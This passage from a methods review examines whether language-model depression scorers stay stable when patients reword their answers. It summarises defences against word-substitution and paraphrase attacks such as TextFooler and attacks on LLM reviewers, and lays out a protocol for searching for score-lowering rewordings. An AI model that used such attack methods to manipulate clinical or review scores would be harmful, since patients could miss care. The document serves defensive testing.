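The synonym list limits the guarantee further. The proof requires two copies to be identical whenever they keep none of the changed words. If the program looks up replacements for the words it removes, the original word and the attacker's word must lead to the same replacements. A slang word for "tired" that isn't on the list breaks this condition. In the 2021 benchmark, SAFER's accuracy on attacked news stories was 46.6% when it used the attacker's synonym list and 31.8% when it used a different one.

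Paraphrases cause a bigger problem because the certificate compares texts word by word. Adding one word at the start of a reply shifts every later word and can count as changing the whole reply. Interviews would also require a lot of computation, since the model would have to score a thousand versions of each one.

### Detecting or neutralising suspicious wording

Attack programs often replace common words with rarer synonyms. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, trained BERT both to classify texts and to detect altered ones. When BERT flags a text, a program replaces the rare words and some others with more common synonyms, and BERT classifies the result. This defence raised accuracy on film reviews attacked by TextFooler from 12% to 89%, with no loss on the original reviews. But the researchers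 had trained the detector on TextFooler's output, so this was an easy test.

In a symptom scorer, such a detector might flag people who use dialect or write in a second language. Replacing "knackered" with "tired" could help a model that doesn't know the slang, but another replacement could make crippling tiredness sound ordinary.

Some defences instead hide information that an attacker needs. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) add random noise inside the model so that the attacker misjudges which words matter. Voting can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that SAFER's accuracy on attacked news stories was 78.6% when it counted votes but 31.8% when it averaged the underlying scores, largely because vote counts gave the attacker less information. A screening service could get much of this protection by not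 displaying scores. None of these defences helps someone whose natural wording the model scores wrongly, and added noise makes repeated scores less consistent.

A method called PuRe changes how the model represents text. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, start from the model's final representation of each word, which is a list of numbers. They find the direction in which these lists vary most within a text, called the first principal component, and remove it:

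X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

Each row of X represents one word, and v is the direction to remove. Very common words tend to line up with v, and the team suspects that attacks exploit it. The developer builds this removal into the model and then trains it normally, without attacked examples.

PuRe raised BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 6% to 30% under the TextFooler attack, but lowered its accuracy on the unaltered sentences from 92.1% to 90.9%. It also beat data augmentation, whose benefits levelled off once the training set reached four or five times its original size.

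PuRe was much less effective on Qwen 2.5, a more recent generative model. Removing one component raised accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%. Removing five raised it only to 13.7% and cut accuracy on the original texts from 93.5% to 87.6%. The researchers think larger generative models spread the effects of an attack over several components. PuRe also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

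Abouzaid and colleagues report a much larger gain from the same step on Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy on factual claims under attack rose from 24% to 76%. But accuracy on unaltered claims also rose, from 52% to 82%, whereas PuRe had slightly lowered it for BERT and Qwen. Much of the gain may therefore come from something other than resistance to attacks, such as differences in training.

Their full system can also refuse to answer when the model's answer seems uncertain. The best version refused 81% of attacked claims and 14% of ordinary ones. It was right on 89% of the attacked claims it answered. That implies wrong answers to about 2% of all attacked claims, but the paper gives an attack success rate of 13%. By either figure, the system stops most attacks by refusing to answer. A symptom scorer that refused 14% of ordinary conversations would leave about one person in seven without a score.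 It would probably refuse most often when people described their symptoms vaguely, because vague descriptions make the score uncertain even without an attack.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) considers defences against an attack that paraphrases a research paper's abstract to raise the numerical score a language model gives the paper. The model's reviews of the altered papers had higher perplexity (their wording was harder to predict), which could serve as a warning sign. Paraphrasing the submission again before the review undid part of the attack, perhaps because this removed some of the words the attacker had chosen. A symptom scorer could also paraphrase messages, but it would have to check that each new version kept the frequency and severity of the symptoms described.

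### Extracting facts before scoring

A scorer can separate what a person reports from how they express it. One model records the symptom, its frequency, its duration and its effect on daily life, and a second step assigns the grade without seeing the original words. For example, one person writes, "I've been knackered ten days out of the last fourteen and I've stopped cooking." Another writes, "On ten of the past fourteen days I had no energy, and I no longer cook." The model records both as fatigue on ten days in fourteen and no longer cooking. Ten days is more than half, so a fixed rule gives both people a 2 on the PHQ-8 fatigue item.

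Several recent systems for assessing depression use parts of this design. The extraction model in *EDA* (2026) is instructed not to estimate scores. It records quotations that support each PHQ-9 symptom, along with explicit denials, uncertainties and other possible explanations, such as illness or medication. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) marks each symptom as present, absent or unclear, which avoids treating an unmentioned symptom as a 0. But these labels leave out frequency, which is needed for a PHQ-9 grade.

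*From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (2026) adds a program that keeps a quotation only if the same words appear in the person's post, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and quotation marks. This catches invented quotations, but not genuine quotations that the model assigned to the wrong symptom or relevant sentences that it missed.

The scoring step also has to use the facts that the questionnaire scores. *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) finds relevant passages, then tells the model to consider each symptom's presence, frequency and effect on well-being. The PHQ-8 scores only frequency, so emotional language can also influence the score through the model's judgement of well-being.

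Some evidence suggests that a structured assessment improves accuracy. *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?* (2025) compared questionnaire-based scoring of social-media users with asking GPT-4o mini directly whether each user was depressed. The direct question was among the least accurate methods, and a combination of three questionnaires did best, with an F1 score of 0.60. The comparison did not test the effect of rewording.

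Extracting facts before scoring still leaves a system vulnerable to rewording, because an unusual phrase can mislead the model that does the extracting. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, having models fill in a form halved the accuracy gap between clinical and patient voices but made the models less accurate in every voice. Developers should therefore compare both the extracted facts and the final scores across rewordings.

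### Averaging over paraphrases

A service could paraphrase a message several times, score every version and average the scores. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one paraphrase to the next, but not errors that all the paraphrases share.

Let T be the correct total and B the shared bias. The score for paraphrase i is then T + B + eᵢ, where eᵢ is an error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. If the errors of any two paraphrases have correlation ρ, the expected squared error of an average over k paraphrases is

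B² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ k.

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) derives the same formula for averages of judgements by people or language models.

Suppose a person's correct PHQ-8 total is 11, but the scorer misinterprets how they describe tiredness and rates every paraphrase 1.5 points too low on average. Let σ be 2 points. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the formula above) for independent errors and for a correlation of 0.7. The last column assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

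| Paraphrases averaged | Typical error, independent | Typical error, correlation 0.7 | Chance of a total of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 31% |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 23% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1% |

Averaging scores across paraphrases makes the result more precise but brings it closer to 9.5, which is below the threshold for a positive screen. The screen should be positive, but with 100 paraphrases it almost never is. Recalibration with local questionnaires can correct a bias that affects everybody, but not one that affects only people who speak in a particular way.

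High correlations between models' errors on the same question are plausible. They were 0.70 to 0.95 in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), where language models estimated numerical quantities. Using different models helps only partly. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) had 32 models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that 33% to 45% of the variation in their errors was shared and remained after averaging.

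Nine paraphrases also require nine rounds of writing, checking and scoring. If the paraphrasing model tends to turn "most days" into "often", averaging the scores adds a new bias shared across the paraphrases.

### Follow-up questions, questionnaires and referral

A scoring system can use follow-up questions to get facts that a message leaves out. *AgentMental* (2025) gives the example of a patient who says only "I do have insomnia", without saying how often or for how long. After each answer, one model in the AgentMental system rates the need for a follow-up from 0 to 2, and another generates a question if the rating is above a set threshold.

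Asking a question such as "On how many of the last fourteen nights did you sleep badly?" is probably the most useful defence against natural rewording. It prompts the person to answer with a number, which has few synonyms, and it gives the scorer information that training or averaging could not recover. It doesn't work if the scorer treats a vague phrase as a sufficient answer and never asks, as can happen in SINAI's system.

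Extra questions take time, and some developers are trying to ask fewer. *MAQuA* (2025) describes a method that chooses the most informative next question and reaches a stable depression score with 71% fewer questions than a random order. But with fewer answers, the wording of each one affects the score more, so a score that further questions would barely change can still depend heavily on how the person phrased a few answers.

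A service that needs a PHQ-9 total can also give people the PHQ-9. They choose from four fixed answers for each question, so no model has to interpret their words. People can still misreport their symptoms or click through carelessly, and a questionnaire can't provide continuous monitoring between appointments. A service could use both the questionnaire and a model that scores conversations, and ask a clinician to review cases where the two scores differ.

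A clinician can also review cases where the scorer is uncertain, for instance when the total is close to 10 or when paraphrases produce totals on both sides of 10. Song and colleagues used a similar rule for social-media posts. A small model made the final decision on short posts when it was confident, which covered about 68% of all posts, and passed the rest to more models. Because no people reviewed the posts at that second stage, the results don't show how well referral to people would work.

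Referral can take a lot of clinicians' time. If Lin had referred everyone on whom the recalibrated raters disagreed too much, clinicians would have had to review nearly half of the people with positive questionnaires. Referral based on disagreement also misses errors that stay the same across paraphrases. In the averaging example, 100 paraphrases would produce a steady 9.5, so a rule based only on disagreement between averages would not refer the case. Clinicians who review a referred case need to see the original messages, because a summary may repeat the scorer's mistake.

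### Stability against sensitivity

A defence that makes a scorer ignore wording can also make it ignore real differences in severity. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) demonstrated this problem with image classifiers. Defences against harmless changes made the classifiers worse at detecting small changes that altered the correct label according to human judges. Some of the classifiers came with a valid proof that changes this small could not affect their answer, so they kept the same answer even when the correct label had changed.

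A synonym list can cause the same problem. Suppose the list allows "every day" to become "now and then", and the correct PHQ-8 grades for the two versions are 3 and 1. A scorer guaranteed to grade both equally must be wrong by at least one point on one of them. If it learns to give both a 2, it will pass a stability test while overrating mild tiredness and underrating severe tiredness. Chiang and Lee found that many automatic synonym lists contain errors of this kind.

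Developers can reduce the conflict by deciding separately for each questionnaire which differences in wording should change the grade. For the PHQ-8, they could train the scorer to give equal grades to pairs of texts that differ in tone but report the same number of days, and different grades to pairs that keep the tone but change the number of days. They could not reuse these pairs for the BDI-II, because some differences in intensity must change its grades.

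Accuracy and resistance to rewording still conflict when a person doesn't say how often they have a symptom and the strength of their words is the only clue. Ignoring that clue makes the scorer somewhat less accurate, but using it makes the score easier to change through wording. Asking the person for a frequency, such as how many days they felt tired, avoids this trade-off.

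## How to test whether a scorer survives rewording

A clinic or research team could test a symptom scorer for sensitivity to rewording by combining methods from neighbouring fields, where researchers have already used nearly every step needed. For each person, the team runs the scorer on the original words, on natural rewordings, and on rewordings chosen to change the total score. Clinicians check that the rewordings kept the facts, and the team then compares how much the scores changed.

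### Fix the scorer and measure its rerun noise

The team first chooses the whole rater configuration, including compression, software and transcription, and holds it constant, as Lin's checks require. This configuration should match the one the service uses. For example, if the service runs its model at a temperature that allows some randomness, the team should not test it at temperature 0, because the results may not apply to the scorer in use.

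The next step is to score each original several times. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 16 invented medical cases ten times each, with nothing changed between runs. The model made six yes-or-no decisions per case, and the decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a team has to measure how much its own scorer varies between identical runs.

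Setting the temperature to 0 removes much, but not always all, of this noise. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave consistent results, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave different results in 2.3% of comparisons. The experiments in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) therefore include ten reruns of every item, even with a fixed model version and a temperature of 0.

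A hosted model can change without notice, so Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the conditions in random order and recording the time of each run. The instruction must also stay identical across conditions. In their pilot, the model declined a request, and they reissued it with extra wording in only one condition, which made the comparisons for two of the six decisions unusable.

Loweimi and colleagues checked numerical scores in two ways. A Friedman test shows whether some runs score people systematically higher than others. An intraclass correlation measures how well the runs agree on each person's score, where values below 0.5 count as poor and values above 0.9 as excellent.

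### Write natural rewordings and chosen ones

Alkaeed and colleagues give a good example of how to produce natural rewordings. They told the rewriting model not to change severity, timing or negation, to list its changes, and to leave the text alone when it couldn't make a requested change safely. A program rejected versions too similar to the original or to one another. For a PHQ-8 test, the instructions should also prohibit changing how often a symptom occurs.

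It helps to test different types of rewording separately. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses one set of texts with new synonyms and another with new sentence structure. It logs every word replaced, so a reviewer can check each swap. The software tool *perturber* (2026) also separates these two types and adds free paraphrases.

A program finds the chosen rewordings by searching for versions that change the score. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a set of altered tasks for testing models that make decisions, describes a suitable procedure. Two outside models first attempt each altered task, which is kept only if both still reach the correct answer. The program then favours tasks that mislead more of the six models on a panel, and people review every text edit. Other models are left out of the selection, so researchers can test whether the wordings mislead them too.

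A clinic would search for rewordings that lower its own scorer's output, then score the most effective one again in fresh runs. Without the fresh runs, random variation could be mistaken for a successful attack. Suppose ten rewordings have no effect, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points below the average, and the same rewording will usually score closer to the average in a fresh run. The search should not change any statement about suicide or self-harm, and the team should keep successful rewordings private.

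Chosen rewordings and natural ones should change a similar share of the text. If the chosen ones replaced far more words, the amount of change could explain their larger effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether patients could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of its decisions, and those that changed 60% altered 14%.

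Yang and colleagues also show why natural rewordings are needed as a comparison. Changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam questions, but paraphrasing a single sentence altered 14.1%, so the gender result alone is not good evidence of bias. They then repeated part of the MedPerturb analysis of gender and tone with two Llama models. Fourteen of 24 effects exceeded rerun noise, but 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. In a test of a symptom scorer, the gap between reruns and natural rewordings measures general sensitivity to wording, while the gap between natural and chosen rewordings measures how much an attacker gains by choosing the wording.

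### Use blind clinician grades as the reference

Different clinicians grade the original and reworded versions of each interview. Gourabathina and colleagues did this for triage decisions, with three physicians reading each version. In Alkaeed's study, by contrast, the clinician compared the two texts directly and was blinded only to the language models' verdicts. Direct comparison helps clinicians spot altered facts, but it doesn't show what grade a clinician would give each text on its own.

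In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists compared two AI interviewers without knowing the hypothesis, which system had produced each transcript, or that the transcripts came in pairs. The researchers labelled the transcripts with random codes and removed formatting that might have identified the system. A rewording test needs the same precautions, because a clinician who suspects that a text is a paraphrase may grade it differently.

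The team keeps a pair only if the clinicians' grades match, but this rule has to allow for ordinary disagreement. Suppose two panels that read the same text agree on any one PHQ-8 item 90% of the time. If their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all eight items only 43% of the time, so requiring a complete match would reject more than half of the transcripts even if nobody had reworded them. It is more practical to require a match only on the items that the rewording touched. If there are two such items, the same panels would agree on both 81% of the time. The team can measure the actual agreement rate by sending some unchanged originals to both panels.

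An entailment check in both directions should remove obvious failures before clinicians review the pairs. The team should also report results for the pairs that clinicians reject. Some of those pairs change the facts, but others describe symptoms so vaguely that clinicians disagree, and a scorer may be least stable on those descriptions.

### What to report

The table lists the main measures for a scorer that uses the PHQ-8. The team should calculate each one for reruns, natural rewordings and chosen rewordings.

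| Measure | How to calculate it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed shift | Average of new total minus original total | Shows whether rewording tends to raise or lower scores |
| Mean absolute shift per item | Average size of the change in each item's grade, ignoring direction | Catches changes that cancel out in the total |
| Downward decision flips | Share of people who move from 10 or more to below 10 | These people could miss further assessment |
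| Upward decision flips | Share of people who move from below 10 to 10 or more | These people could have an unnecessary assessment |
| Worst case per person | Largest rise and largest fall across one person's rewordings | Estimates what repeated attempts could achieve |
| Unusable answers | Share of texts for which the scorer gives no valid score | A rewording that prevents a score also affects care |

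A test should report flip rates by severity band because flips concentrate near the threshold. With a threshold of 10, an overall flip rate of 12% could mean that 40% of decisions flip for people with total scores from 8 to 12 and fewer than 3% for everyone else. Comparisons between groups, such as native and second-language speakers, should therefore use people with similar total scores. Otherwise, a group with more people near the threshold will look more sensitive to wording than it is.

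Flip rates also miss any change in score that doesn't cross the threshold. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on flips were much worse at detecting real effects than measures that used the model's full probabilities. Some commercial models don't reveal those probabilities, but a symptom scorer's totals and item grades still contain more information than the screening decision. For each person, the team can take the size of the score change after rewording, subtract the size of the change when the same text is rerun, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

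### An example with 200 transcripts

Suppose a team has 200 transcripts, one per person, each with one natural rewording that the clinicians accepted. When the scorer scores the same text twice, its decision flips for 10 people (5%). It flips for 24 people (12%) between the original and the reworded version. The excess is 14 people, or 7 percentage points.

The figure of 14 counts extra flips, and the number of people whose chances depend on the wording may be much higher. Let p be the probability that the scorer flags a person from the original text, and q the probability that it flags them from the rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the chance of different decisions from one run of each version is

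½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The term before the plus sign is the average rerun noise of the two versions, so the team has to rerun the rewordings as well as the originals. The effect of wording appears only as a square. If a rewording raises someone's chance of being flagged from 30% to 50%, the average rerun noise is 46% and the chance of a flip is 50%, so the 20-point effect adds only 4 points.

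In the example, the 14 extra flips could come from 14 people whose decisions the rewording reverses every time. They could equally come from 56 people whose chance of being flagged changes by 50 percentage points, since each adds a quarter of a flip on average. If rewording changed everyone's chance by 10 points, it would add only two flips among 200 people, which the team would probably not notice. A flip rate no higher than rerun noise is therefore weak evidence that wording has no effect.

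The direction of the flips also matters. If 18 of the 24 flips are downward and six are upward, the scorer flags 12 fewer people after rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend an exact McNemar test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both directions were equally likely. Here it is about 2%. If the split were 12 and 12, the test would detect no shift in either direction, even though rewording still caused more flips than rerunning did.

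### Compare the worst of ten with the worst of ten

A worst-case measure counts a person if any of several rewordings flips the decision, so it will count more people as a team tries more versions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a code-writing model's measured loss grew as the number of altered versions rose from one to ten. It recommends five versions as a compromise between computation and strength.

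Rerun noise accumulates in the same way. In the example, a single rerun flips 5% of decisions. If the decisions for all 200 people are equally unstable, about 50 people (25%) will get at least one decision in ten reruns that differs from their first. If the decision is equally likely to go either way for a tenth of the people and fixed for everyone else, about 20 people (10%) will.

Suppose that at least one of ten rewordings flips the decision for 60 people. If a single rerun of the original text flips the decision for ten people, subtracting them would attribute 50 flips to wording. Subtracting everyone whose decision flips on at least one of ten reruns would leave between 10 and 40. The team can find the exact number by scoring each original ten more times.

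### Check that real changes move the score

The team also needs directional controls, in which the facts change and the score should change accordingly. It reports how often the affected item's grade changes by the correct amount and how often the grades of unrelated items stay the same.

Editing the person's own statement is better than adding a new one, which may contradict the rest of the text. Novikova and Shkaruta added fixed sentences to existing texts, so a sentence about feeling rested could follow a complaint of exhaustion. They also used their three models to choose which depressed-sounding sentences to include, then tested the same models on them.

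Yang and colleagues checked their test with one change that had to affect the answer and one that should not. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, 87% of one model's answers changed, and 96% of another's. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the same question. A team testing a symptom scorer could change tiredness from "every day" to "not at all", and separately change the name of a town. If the change in tiredness doesn't affect the score, the scorer or the test procedure has a fault, and the team can't interpret the other results until it fixes it.

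A scorer's response to rewording should be reported together with its response to real changes in symptoms. Suppose one scorer's output moves by 0.9 points when the correct grade changes by one, and by 0.1 when only the wording changes. For another scorer, the corresponding figures are 0.2 and 0.05. The second scorer is less affected by wording but much worse at measuring symptoms.

### How many people the test needs

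Two hundred people are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely. If the 5% and 12% in the example came from independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the excess would run from about 2 to 12 percentage points. Halving the interval's width would take about 800 people. Since both rates come from the same people, the paired bootstrap that Yang and colleagues use is a better method. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the 200 people, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both rates each time.

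Bellibatlu and colleagues plan for enough cases to expect 25 flips even if the change being tested has no effect. If 5% of cases flip when rerun, that takes 500 cases. They describe 25 as an illustration, and a proper calculation must also account for the smallest effect the team wants to detect. Estimates from a small pilot can be unreliable. Their estimate of the number of cases needed rose from 184 after four pilot cases to 289 after sixteen.

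Ten rewordings of one transcript improve the estimate for that person but don't count as ten people. A team with a limited budget could include extra people with symptom totals near 10, then weight the results to match the service's usual patients. Even so, reporting results separately for several groups may require more interviews than most public collections contain, such as the 189 in DAIC-WOZ.

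### Simulated patients, real patients and privacy

A team can set the correct symptom scores in advance by using simulated patients. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) assigns each simulated client a grade for each of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms before every counselling session. One language model then plays the client, using tested cues to show the symptoms, while another plays the counsellor. A team could generate several conversations from the same eight grades, each in a different style of speech, and check whether the scorer gives them the same total. Clinicians would still have to confirm that the conversations revealed the symptoms equally clearly.

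Simulation also allows live interviews, in which a vague answer can change the next question, but the results depend partly on the simulator. *KlinikeBench* (2026) ranks language models on how well they interview simulated patients. When GPT-5.4-mini played the patients, GPT-6 Astra came first, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 played them, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 tied for first. Changing the simulator required new conversations, so ordinary variation between conversations may explain part of the difference. A live rewording test would therefore need repeated conversations in both the original and the reworded style.

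Real interviews are better evidence of how patients talk, but privacy rules limit how a team can use them. The licences for DAIC-WOZ and its extension required Lin to process the transcripts locally, and no text went to an outside service. The same limit would apply to every tool that processes the transcripts in a rewording test, including the paraphrasing model and the entailment checker. A local paraphraser may be weaker than a commercial one and make more mistakes, so clinicians would have to reject more pairs.

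A practical compromise is to use real transcripts with local models and simulated ones with hosted models. Even if the service already sends conversations to a hosted scorer, the team should check whether patients' consent and the service's contracts cover testing. The clinicians who regrade the interviews also need permission to read them.

### What reporting guidelines require

The main guideline for medical research with language models is TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) published as a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. It covers most of what another team would need to repeat a rewording test:

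- the model's name, version and last training date, and for closed models the date on which the researchers ran it;
- the prompts, how the researchers developed them, and settings such as temperature and random seed;
- how the researchers turned outputs into scores and chose any threshold;
- the qualifications of human assessors, their instructions and how well they agreed;
- ethical approval, consent, funding, and access to data and code.

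The TRIPOD-LLM checklist has no item requiring researchers to reword the patient's input. Consistency of outputs appears in two items, one on prompts and settings and one on output quality. The second applies to tasks such as question answering and summarisation, but not to classification, the category closest to screening. A study can therefore follow the checklist fully without reporting whether a paraphrase would change the model's scores.

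Other checklists overlap with it. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) covers medical studies, and *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) covers psychology and related fields. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, although *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that the checklist's length may discourage people from using it.

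Besides the items on whichever checklist it follows, a team should report its rules for rewriting, the number of versions it tried, the share that clinicians rejected, and the rerun noise for both originals and rewordings. It should also decide before scoring anything how many downward flips it would accept. No guideline or regulator has set that number, and a team that chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any result look like a pass.
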